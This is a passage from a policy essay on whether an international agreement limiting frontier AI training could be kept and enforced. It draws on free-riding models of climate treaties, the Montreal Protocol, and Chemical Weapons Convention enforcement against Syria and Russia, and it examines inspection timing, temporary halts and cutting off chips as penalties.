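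A simple freeze is unattractive to China because it would preserve the American lead. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) instead argue that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat while the United States obeys. If they are right, verification is more important, but China's plan to cheat does not by itself rule out an agreement that the United States could check.

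A deeper difference from the Cold War, according to an article in War on the Rocks, is that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it could not escape destruction by the other, whereas an AI race might end with one country holding a lasting monopoly. If the leading country could control its AI, it would have a strong reason to keep racing. If it could not, it would be in as much danger as its rival, and both would have a reason to stop even if their capabilities were unequal. The effect of unequal capabilities therefore depends partly on whether governments believe the warnings about loss of control.

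Countries that accept a limit could now get more in return than in 2023. That year, Robichaud doubted that an international agency was needed to spread the benefits of AI, because companies already seemed likely to sell it widely. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in June 2026 it also blocked foreign citizens from using two Anthropic models. Countries without frontier developers might accept a training limit in return for reliable access to such models. China would probably want chips as well, but each chip the United States supplied would help China catch up and add to the number inspectors had to track.

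## Why climate agreements have struggled, and what made the ozone treaty different

A training limit that prevents a disaster also protects the countries that ignored it, and those countries keep whatever they earned from training. Economists call this free riding, and it has weakened climate agreements since the 1990s. The sceptics' second premise, that every capable state must join, rests partly on the fear that free riders would ruin a smaller agreement. Research on environmental treaties gives a more exact idea of how many members a treaty can keep and what can raise that number.

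### How many members a treaty can keep

No court can force a state to keep a treaty. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender appear there or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would react. The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share the problem.

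Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 1, and each country's cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. A country acting alone would lose 0.6, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If k countries cut, each of them nets 0.4k − 1, and each country that doesn't cut gets 0.4k without bearing any cost.

| Countries that cut | Net gain of each | Gain of each outsider | What happens next |
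|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Both stop |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Nobody leaves or joins |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | One leaves and gets 1.2 |
| 100 | 39 | No outsiders | One leaves and gets 39.6 |

The treaty is stable with three members. If one left, the other two would each pay 1 for a benefit of 0.8, so they would stop cutting too, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. A fourth country would net 0.6 by joining but gets 1.2 by staying out, because the other three will keep cutting without it.

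If all 100 countries cut emissions, each would gain a net 39, or 3,900 in total. The three-member treaty produces a total gain of 117, which is 3% of that, and nearly all of it goes to countries outside the treaty.

*Transfers, self-enforcing agreements and climate cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2018) notes that, in theory, countries that deal with one another year after year could keep everyone cutting emissions by threatening to stop if anybody leaves, provided they care enough about the future. It adds that 30 years of climate talks suggest otherwise. One reason may be that few would believe the threat. In the example, if one of the 100 countries left, the other 99 would still gain 38.6 each by carrying on. In the three-member treaty the threat is believable, because the two remaining members would be better off stopping.

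In this example, the number of members a treaty can keep is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by the benefit it gives each country. That is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so three members. If a cut gave each country only 0.03, a treaty could keep 34 members, but there would be much less to gain, since each country would net only 2 even if all 100 cut. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. Whether an agreement among the states that can train frontier models can last therefore depends on how much each state gains from another's restraint, as well as on how many states there are.

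### Kyoto: binding targets for some

Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Kyoto exempted China and India, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto as contrary to US economic interests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*.

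Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. Negotiators who fix one problem often make another worse. After the United States refused to join, Canada and Japan would ratify only if the rules gave them generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land and forests. This kept them in the treaty but reduced what it achieved. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions. By 2005 its emissions were 29% below that, so it could join without doing anything and sell its surplus to others. Canada's emissions were 25% above their 1990 level in 2005, and it later left the treaty.

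Economists disagree about whether Kyoto reduced emissions even in the countries with targets. Each study has to estimate what those countries would have emitted without the treaty.

In a 2012 study of 40 countries, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that Kyoto's targets reduced emissions inside a country by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. Countries that expected to cut emissions anyway may have been readier to ratify, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To account for this, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign of a country's general willingness to join treaties, since joining the court should not affect emissions.

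Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared individual countries that had Kyoto targets with "synthetic" versions of them. A synthetic Italy, for example, would be a weighted average of countries without targets, with the weights chosen so that its emissions before the treaty matched Italy's. They found very little evidence that the treaty had any effect. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a more general form of the same method and found that emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty.

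These results depend on which countries serve as the comparison and on how a study treats other shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Even the favourable estimates are small. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, so a 7% cut everywhere would have offset little more than four years of growth, and Kyoto's targets covered only some countries. Aichele and Felbermayr's result also supports the sceptics' first premise, because it suggests that some polluting work moved to countries without targets.

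### Paris: targets that each country sets for itself

Members of the Paris Agreement submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but face no penalty for missing a target. This design attracted nearly every state, which Kyoto's binding targets could not do. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett called enforcement the biggest challenge for such agreements. One reason he gave, besides free riding, is that a country may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will do the same.

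The United States is the only country ever to have quit the Paris Agreement, first leaving in November 2020 and rejoining in February 2021 (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*). Its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties (World Resources Institute, 2026), including the 1992 UN climate convention, on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February and will be out of the convention a year later (United Nations, 2026). No other country had ever announced that it would leave the convention (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*).

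The UN Environment Programme compares countries' plans with what the Paris goals require. According to its October 2026 figures, reported by Carbon Brief (2026), the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Emissions would have to fall 45% from that level by 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it, but they would fall only 11% to 15% if countries carried out all their pledges. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under their present policies.

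Defenders of the Paris Agreement compare these figures with what experts expected before it. In 2015 the UN projected warming of 3°C to 3.5°C by 2100. The UN Environment Programme says the agreement played a key role in lowering these projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Emissions have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, the programme writes in a summary that Desdemona Despair reposted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

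It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Paris. German subsidies and Chinese factories were making solar panels much cheaper years before the agreement. In Barrett's model, cheaper technology reduces emissions without any treaty, because once a cut costs less than 0.4, each country gains by making it even if no other country does. Paris may have sped up the fall in prices by persuading investors that governments would keep supporting clean energy.

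In the model's three-member example, the others stop cutting emissions when one leaves, but no country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, while the other large economies either reduced their emissions or slowed the growth in them, according to ABC News. This is only one year's evidence, and many of the cuts probably served those countries' own interests, but it suggests that one large country's refusal need not ruin an agreement.

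### What was different about ozone

The Montreal Protocol was meant mainly to eliminate chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A few chemical companies made them, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies were well placed to develop the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed, whereas oil companies can't replace petrol so easily.

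For some countries the benefits were also large enough to justify acting alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that keeping to the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part. In the model's terms, the United States therefore had no reason to free ride.

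Barrett thinks the treaty's design made a large difference, and he warns against attributing its success only to the problem being easy. He contrasts the design with Kyoto's. Montreal set limits for poor countries as well as rich ones, though it gave poor countries more time to meet them, and its cuts were permanent. It limited both each country's production and its consumption, counted as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its obligations by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

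From 1990 rich members also paid into a fund that covered poorer members' cost of complying. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund.

Payments can work in the model too. A fourth country gains 0.6 by staying out, so it will cut if the other three each pay it slightly more than 0.2. Its cut is worth 0.4 to each of them, so they also gain. But each of the three would rather be paid than pay. Montreal's members avoided much of this problem because everyone could see which countries were rich.

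The Montreal Protocol's members tightened it by adjusting or amending it seven times in its first 11 years. Because CFCs trap heat, it has also done more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol, which was written for that purpose. By a 2007 estimate that Barrett cites, Montreal had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

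The Montreal Protocol's strongest incentive to join was a ban on trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals and in products containing them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 partly to protect those exports. Members also considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but dropped the idea after experts advised that customs officers couldn't identify these goods. Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never had to impose the trade ban because the threat had been enough.

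A trade ban changes the incentive to join in the example. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each country loses 0.01 for every country it can't trade with. A country gains 0.6 by free riding, because it saves the cost of 1 but loses the 0.4 benefit from its own cut. If all 99 other countries are members, it would lose 0.99 in trade by staying out, so it joins. If only three others are members, joining would end its trade with the remaining 96, so it stays out. With these numbers, a country is better off joining once at least 80 others are members.

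Full membership and near-total failure can therefore both last, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the others to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call this a coordination game and describe it as the best result that linking trade to a public good can produce. A treaty can help countries coordinate by taking effect only after enough of them have joined. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

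The CWC uses trade in a similar way. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, only to one another. Since April 2000 the treaty has also barred them from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate promising peaceful use. These rules helped win over the American chemical industry. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out, so they evidently value remaining free of the treaty more than the trade they lose.

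The European Union's carbon border charge, a more limited measure, has applied since January 2026 to imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe an amount based on the carbon emitted in production and the EU's carbon price, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. This protects European factories from competitors who pay nothing to pollute, and so discourages companies from moving production abroad.

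Barrett argued in 2008 that border taxes of this kind would reduce such movement but leave free riding in place. In the model, if a country sells a tenth of its carbon-intensive goods to the EU, the charge takes back at most about a tenth of what the country saves by not cutting emissions, or 0.1, so free riding is still worth 0.5. Foreign governments do have some reason to introduce their own carbon prices, since they then collect the money instead of the EU. This is partly why Turkey passed a carbon market law in 2025. But the charge penalizes a country for dirty exports, not for staying outside an agreement.

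A harsher measure, such as a trade ban, would tackle free riding directly, but Barrett sees two dangers. The more severe the ban is, the more it may hurt the countries imposing it, and the less others believe they will impose it. Countries that consider the underlying agreement unfair may also retaliate and start a trade war.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a disaster can sustain an agreement without a trade ban, but only under a condition that AI may not meet. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, split into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group, paying €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each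 member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| What players knew | Groups | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 10 | 8 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 10 | 0 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 | 0 |

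Cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the threshold for disaster, but not when they were unsure only how bad the disaster would be. Groups that knew the threshold gave about 150 chips, and in each of the two that failed, a single player gave far less than promised. Groups that did not know the threshold proposed more, about 166 chips on average, but gave fewer than 80. Sixteen of these 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the disaster. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none avoided it.

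The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is 150 chips and everyone else gives 15, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the ordinary return of €0.05, the chip is worth €0.20 to the player who gives it and costs that player €1. It is worth €2 to the group, so each player would like the others to give.

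With these payoffs, a player would have reason to buy the last expensive chips only if the uncertain range were less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better knowledge of where a danger begins may therefore help cooperation a great deal, but only once that knowledge is quite precise.

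People must also think the disaster is likely. Manfred Milinski and colleagues reported a similar game in 2008, in which groups of six had a known target and faced a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their savings if they missed it. Half the groups reached the target when the chance was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the Paris approach before countries had agreed to it, again using poker chips to represent emissions cuts (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). Some groups of players reviewed one another's pledges and contributions. Barrett (2016) reports that review led players to propose higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more.

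The players set ambitious targets, pledged less and contributed even less. This resembles climate policy closely enough to take seriously, even though the players were students with only a few euros at stake and the games left out allies, elections and trade.

AI resembles the games with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how much compute, or what perplexity, would produce a model that escapes control. A government tempted to exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP could tell itself, perhaps correctly, that the danger begins at 10^27. A treaty can set a precise limit, but exceeding it slightly would not cause a disaster, so fear of disaster alone won't make governments comply. They would need another reason, such as the threat of losing access to chips.

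### Carbon, ozone and AI

AI has some features in common with each problem.

| | Carbon | Ozone | Frontier AI in 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Nearly every economy | A few chemical companies | A few developers, very few makers of advanced chips | Ozone |
| Cost of restraint | High | Modest | High, and borne by leading companies | Carbon |
| Substitute | Becoming cheaper | Available within a few years | None with the same abilities | Carbon |
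| Goods to withhold from outsiders | Almost everything uses energy | CFCs and products containing them | Chips are easy to identify, products made with AI are not | Both |
| Where the danger begins | Uncertain | Damage grows with each tonne | Unknown | Carbon |

The small number of producers is the best reason for optimism. Suppose only the United States and China matter, and a state that holds back loses 1 unit and gives each state, itself included, 0.6. If both hold back, each gains 0.2 overall. If either stops, the other would lose 1 and get back only 0.6 by continuing, so it stops too and neither gains anything. Neither can free ride for long, and the two-member treaty holds for the same reason as the three-member climate treaty.

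This version of the model assumes that each state immediately sees what the other does. If one could cheat unnoticed for a year, it would get 0.6 instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.4, and then lose 0.2 a year once the agreement collapsed. Two years of losses would cancel the gain. If the year of secret training also gave it a one in ten chance of a lasting lead worth 20, the gain from cheating would rise by 2, to 2.4, and it would take 12 years of losses to cancel it. Climate policy has no equivalent, because no country can win a permanent advantage by burning coal for one more year.

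Suspicion alone can have the same effect. If a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival is cheating, its expected gain from holding back is 0.2 − 0.6p, which is negative when p is above one third. Two governments that both intended to comply could still abandon the agreement if each thought there was a 40% chance that the other was cheating. Even imperfect verification could therefore be very valuable if it brought that probability below one third.

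The model also treats each country's restraint as a contribution to a total, like a cut in carbon emissions. Some dangers depend instead on whether every country acts. While smallpox survived in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, and governments cooperated until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. If a single uncontrollable AI anywhere would be enough for a catastrophe, a state that trained one would suffer along with everybody else and gain nothing by free riding, so each government would want to hold back as long as the others did. But a single holdout could undo the work of all the rest, which strengthens the sceptics' second premise in the case where states have most reason to agree.

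If the danger is less absolute than that, a limit could begin with two states and use trade to bring in others. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, and a country such as France or the United Arab Emirates would lose far more by losing access to them than it could gain by training above the limit. The threat of losing access is weaker against China, which makes its own chips and has been under American export controls for four years. Control over chips could therefore help extend an agreement between the United States and China to other countries, but could not easily replace that agreement.

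Negotiators do not have to cover all of AI at once. Barrett recommended splitting the climate problem into separate agreements, each with enforcement that suited it, because he thought a single treaty was only as enforceable as its weakest part. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol did this for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and trap a lot of heat. They agreed to phase these gases down and, from 2033, to ban trade in them with countries outside the agreement. The US Senate, which had opposed the terms of Kyoto by 95 votes to 0, approved this agreement by 69 to 27 in 2022. An agreement to register advanced chips, or to restrict models that help people make pathogens, might be possible even if a general cap on training is not.

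## What happens when a state breaks the rules

Penalising a state takes four steps: detecting a violation, identifying who committed it (attribution), deciding to respond and imposing the penalty. Under the CWC, OPCW staff gather the evidence, and the Executive Council can then give the offending state a deadline to correct the violation. If the state ignores it, the Conference of all members can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, or refer the most serious cases to the UN Security Council. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, a violator would face a penalty in 41% of cases.

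Agreements have failed at different stages of enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, failed to detect the Soviet programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that it took defectors to expose it. Chemical weapons violations have usually been detected, and the problems have come afterwards.

### Syria, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the CWC on 14 September 2013, three weeks after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. It joined under American and Russian pressure to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Within a year, other countries had shipped out the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. The OPCW later confirmed the destruction of all these chemicals and all 27 production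 sites that Syria had declared.

By the spring of 2014, Syrian forces were dropping chlorine from helicopters. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed Syrian forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

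Britain and other members then took the matter to a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where no member has a veto. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. On 27 June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the required two thirds of votes cast. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later and has published five reports. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* covers the first two, and Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* covers the third.

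| Attack | Whom the team blamed | Report | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3 years |
| Douma, April 2018: chlorine, 43 deaths | Syrian air force | January 2023 | Nearly 5 years |
| Marea, September 2015: mustard gas | Islamic State | February 2024 | 8 years |
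| Kafr Zeita, October 2016: chlorine, at least 35 injured | Syrian air force | January 2026 | 9 years |

The OPCW's investigation team cannot compel anyone to supply evidence, and only member states can rule that a state has broken the treaty. For the Kafr Zeita report, the OPCW (2026) reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe a Syrian helicopter carried out the attack. Assad's government had never cooperated with the team, but its successor gave investigators full access to the country for the first time.

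The penalty also came slowly. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. Newsday (2026) reports that no member had received such a penalty before.

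Syria lost its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a light punishment for gassing civilians. The heavier responses came from outside the treaty. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later, after the chemical attack in Douma. The first strike evidently did not deter the Douma attack. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the second strike, but by then the government was winning the war and may have had less reason to use chemical weapons.

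OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes what inspectors have learned since Assad fled in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Of the 26 problems they had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still open. Another 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

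The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although in late May Syria had not completed any of the three measures that members had originally required. Members therefore rewarded cooperation instead of waiting for full compliance. This seems sensible, since the present government did not commit the offence and inspectors need its help. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). A first chemical missile followed in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

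### Russia

Russia is much harder to punish, because it has a veto in the Security Council and can withstand much disapproval. Within six weeks of the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, the OPCW confirmed that Britain had identified the nerve agent correctly, but did not name a culprit. Britain blamed Russia, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. After a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian officials. Russia denied involvement in both cases.

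Navalny died in a Russian prison colony in February 2024. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain concluded that he was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, according to Ukraine's (2026) statement to the Executive Council. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned two Russian research staff over the toxin (The Jerusalem Post, *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*), and the European Union sanctioned six Russians the same month (Ukrainian Centre for Journalistic Investigations, 2026).

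The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping gas grenades from drones to drive its soldiers out of their shelters. The British ambassador, Rampling, said in *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches by October 2025. The Czech Republic (2026) cites a Dutch and German statement that Russia has also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

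In 2024 the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's allegations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent. It has since sent three missions at Ukraine's request. University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that they found tear gas, mainly CS, in grenades and in soil and plants from the front line. The findings identify the chemical but not who used it. Aleshin (2026), writing for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, repeats Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin in January and April 2026.

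The 2018 decision gave OPCW staff a standing mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria. Elsewhere, they can help a state investigate an attack on its own territory if it asks. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants the Executive Council to authorise the OPCW to assign blame for the attacks in Ukraine. By February 2026, members had not opened a formal investigation of Russia, although they had issued statements, asked Moscow for clarification and kept it from co-chairing the Council (FDD, 2026). In November 2026, Russia lost its fourth consecutive election to the Council, with 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

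Wang Daxue, a senior Chinese arms control official, complained in November 2025 that OPCW members increasingly vote instead of seeking consensus (China Daily, 2025). An AI agreement would have to settle early whether penalties require consensus or only a majority vote. A violator can block its own punishment if consensus is required, but China may not join an agreement that lets a majority impose penalties, and the United States might not either.

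### What the treaty achieved anyway

The CWC reduced the chemical weapons available to Syria's government but did not stop it from using gas. Syria kept some sarin, and an attack with it on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed about 90 people, but its forces mostly resorted to chlorine, which is far less deadly. The 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that left the country in 2014 could have killed many more people, or been captured by Islamic State, which seized several Syrian military bases that summer.

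Russia's case is similar. It once declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, yet there is no public evidence that it has used nerve gas on the battlefield in Ukraine. The treaty may be only part of the reason, since Bret Devereaux would say that nerve gas is of little use to a modern army. But other states accuse Russia of limited, deniable violations, which suggests that it still sees some disadvantage in breaking the ban openly.

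Partial compliance with a chemical weapons ban is valuable because the harm depends largely on the quantity of weapons. Partial compliance with a limit on AI training would be worth much less if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe.

### Penalties a state can walk away from

Kyoto had a more exact penalty than the CWC. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each tonne it emitted over the target, along with the right to sell emission allowances. A country with an allowance of 500 million tonnes that emitted 600 million would therefore lose 130 million from its next allowance. Scott Barrett objected during the first period that the country could cancel this penalty because it would help negotiate that next allowance. If everyone expected the allowance to be 480 million tonnes, the country could hold out for 610 million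 and still have 480 million after the deduction.

Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing its emissions target by leaving the treaty. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended. North Korea similarly announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, while in dispute with inspectors, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

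Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its case shows what penalties can achieve and how they can fail. In August 2002 an opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found that Iran had broken its obligations. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the agency can only report a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the sites were exposed. Pressure and negotiation eventually produced the 2015 deal, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

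The International Atomic Energy Agency had confirmed that Iran was keeping the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped complying. A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if complying ends the penalty, and Iran had learned that it might not. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The bombing damaged the known sites, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which left other governments knowing less about its nuclear programme than before. In the following months the inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

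### Whether enforcement clauses make treaties work

A few famous cases cannot show how treaties usually turn out. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

One review found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed able to improve a treaty's results in those fields. The review also found that successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, rather than through slow legal processes.

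This counts against David Manheim's claim that most treaties do some good, and it supports the sceptics' third premise, that members must be able to respond to violations. But states choose which treaties to join and are probably more willing to accept enforcement of rules they already plan to follow, so enforcement clauses may reflect commitment as much as they cause success. The underlying studies also often compare members with non-members, which is hard to do for the CWC because almost every state belongs. Finally, an average gives little weight to rare successes, even though one treaty that prevented a nuclear war would outweigh many that missed their targets.

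Treaty members also do not always use the penalties available to them. The CWC has allowed penalties since 1997, but members first used them in 2021, against Syria.

### A month to respond

AI leaves far less time. The table compares the length of several responses with the 29 days that 100,000 H100s need for 10^26 FLOP.

| Process | Time | Runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| CWC challenge inspection, from first warning to the end | 8.5 days | Less than a third of one |
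| Deadline the Executive Council gave Syria in 2020 | 90 days | 3 |
| Syria: from the Ltamenah attacks to suspension | 4 years | 51 |
| Iran: from exposure to the first UN sanctions | 4 years | 55 |
| Kafr Zeita: from attack to attribution | 9 years | 117 |

Only the inspection is fast enough to finish during a training run. If analysts needed ten days to notice a suspicious run and inspectors finished 8.5 days later, governments would have about ten days left to decide what to do. A lower training limit would eliminate that margin. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, while inspectors with the CWC's powers might not get inside until the fifth day.

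Identifying the violator should be easier than it was in Syria, because a data centre has an address and an owner, but the outcome is harder to reverse. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes less than half an hour to send over a fast connection. Inspectors could watch Syria's chemicals leave on ships, but they could never confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a file. Penalties after the training run cannot undo it, but they can discourage the next violation and limit how widely the state uses the model, since serving many users takes many chips.

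An AI agreement therefore needs a response that starts before anyone has proved a violation. Challenge inspections are a useful precedent because they go ahead unless a large majority of the Executive Council objects. The parties to an AI treaty could apply the same rule to temporary halts. If one party reported a suspected violation, the site would stop training until inspectors had finished, unless a large majority objected.

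Such halts would often be unnecessary. If each of 160 large data centres had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, there would be about 19 false alarms a year, probably far more than real violations. Sanctions should therefore not follow automatically from an alarm. A halt is more tolerable, because developers save snapshots of a model during training and can resume from the last one. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 H100s for ten days would waste about $48 million. The parties could share that cost when inspectors found nothing, which would also discourage governments from raising alarms just to slow a rival.

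A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Non-Proliferation Treaty on about three months' notice, which is enough time for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A similar notice period in an AI agreement would protect the other parties only if monitoring continued until the last day, and even then the departing state could start a forbidden run the next day. The parties could require a departing state to give up the chips it had received under the agreement.

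### Cutting off chips, and economic sanctions

The most natural penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator, as Robert Trager and colleagues proposed for countries without a certificate. This would work over years, because the violator would keep the chips it already has. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, the violator's share of it will fall by two thirds each year. That is a serious loss for a government that wants to stay at the frontier, but it would not interrupt a training run already in progress. China would lose less because it makes its own chips.

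Engineers could make the cut-off immediate by designing chips that need regular permission to keep working. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described a scheme in which a chip stops when its digital licence runs out. Deciding who issues the licences would be difficult. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off from abroad, which Nvidia denied. No major country would give a rival the power to shut down its data centres, though it might accept a shutdown system that several parties had to operate together.

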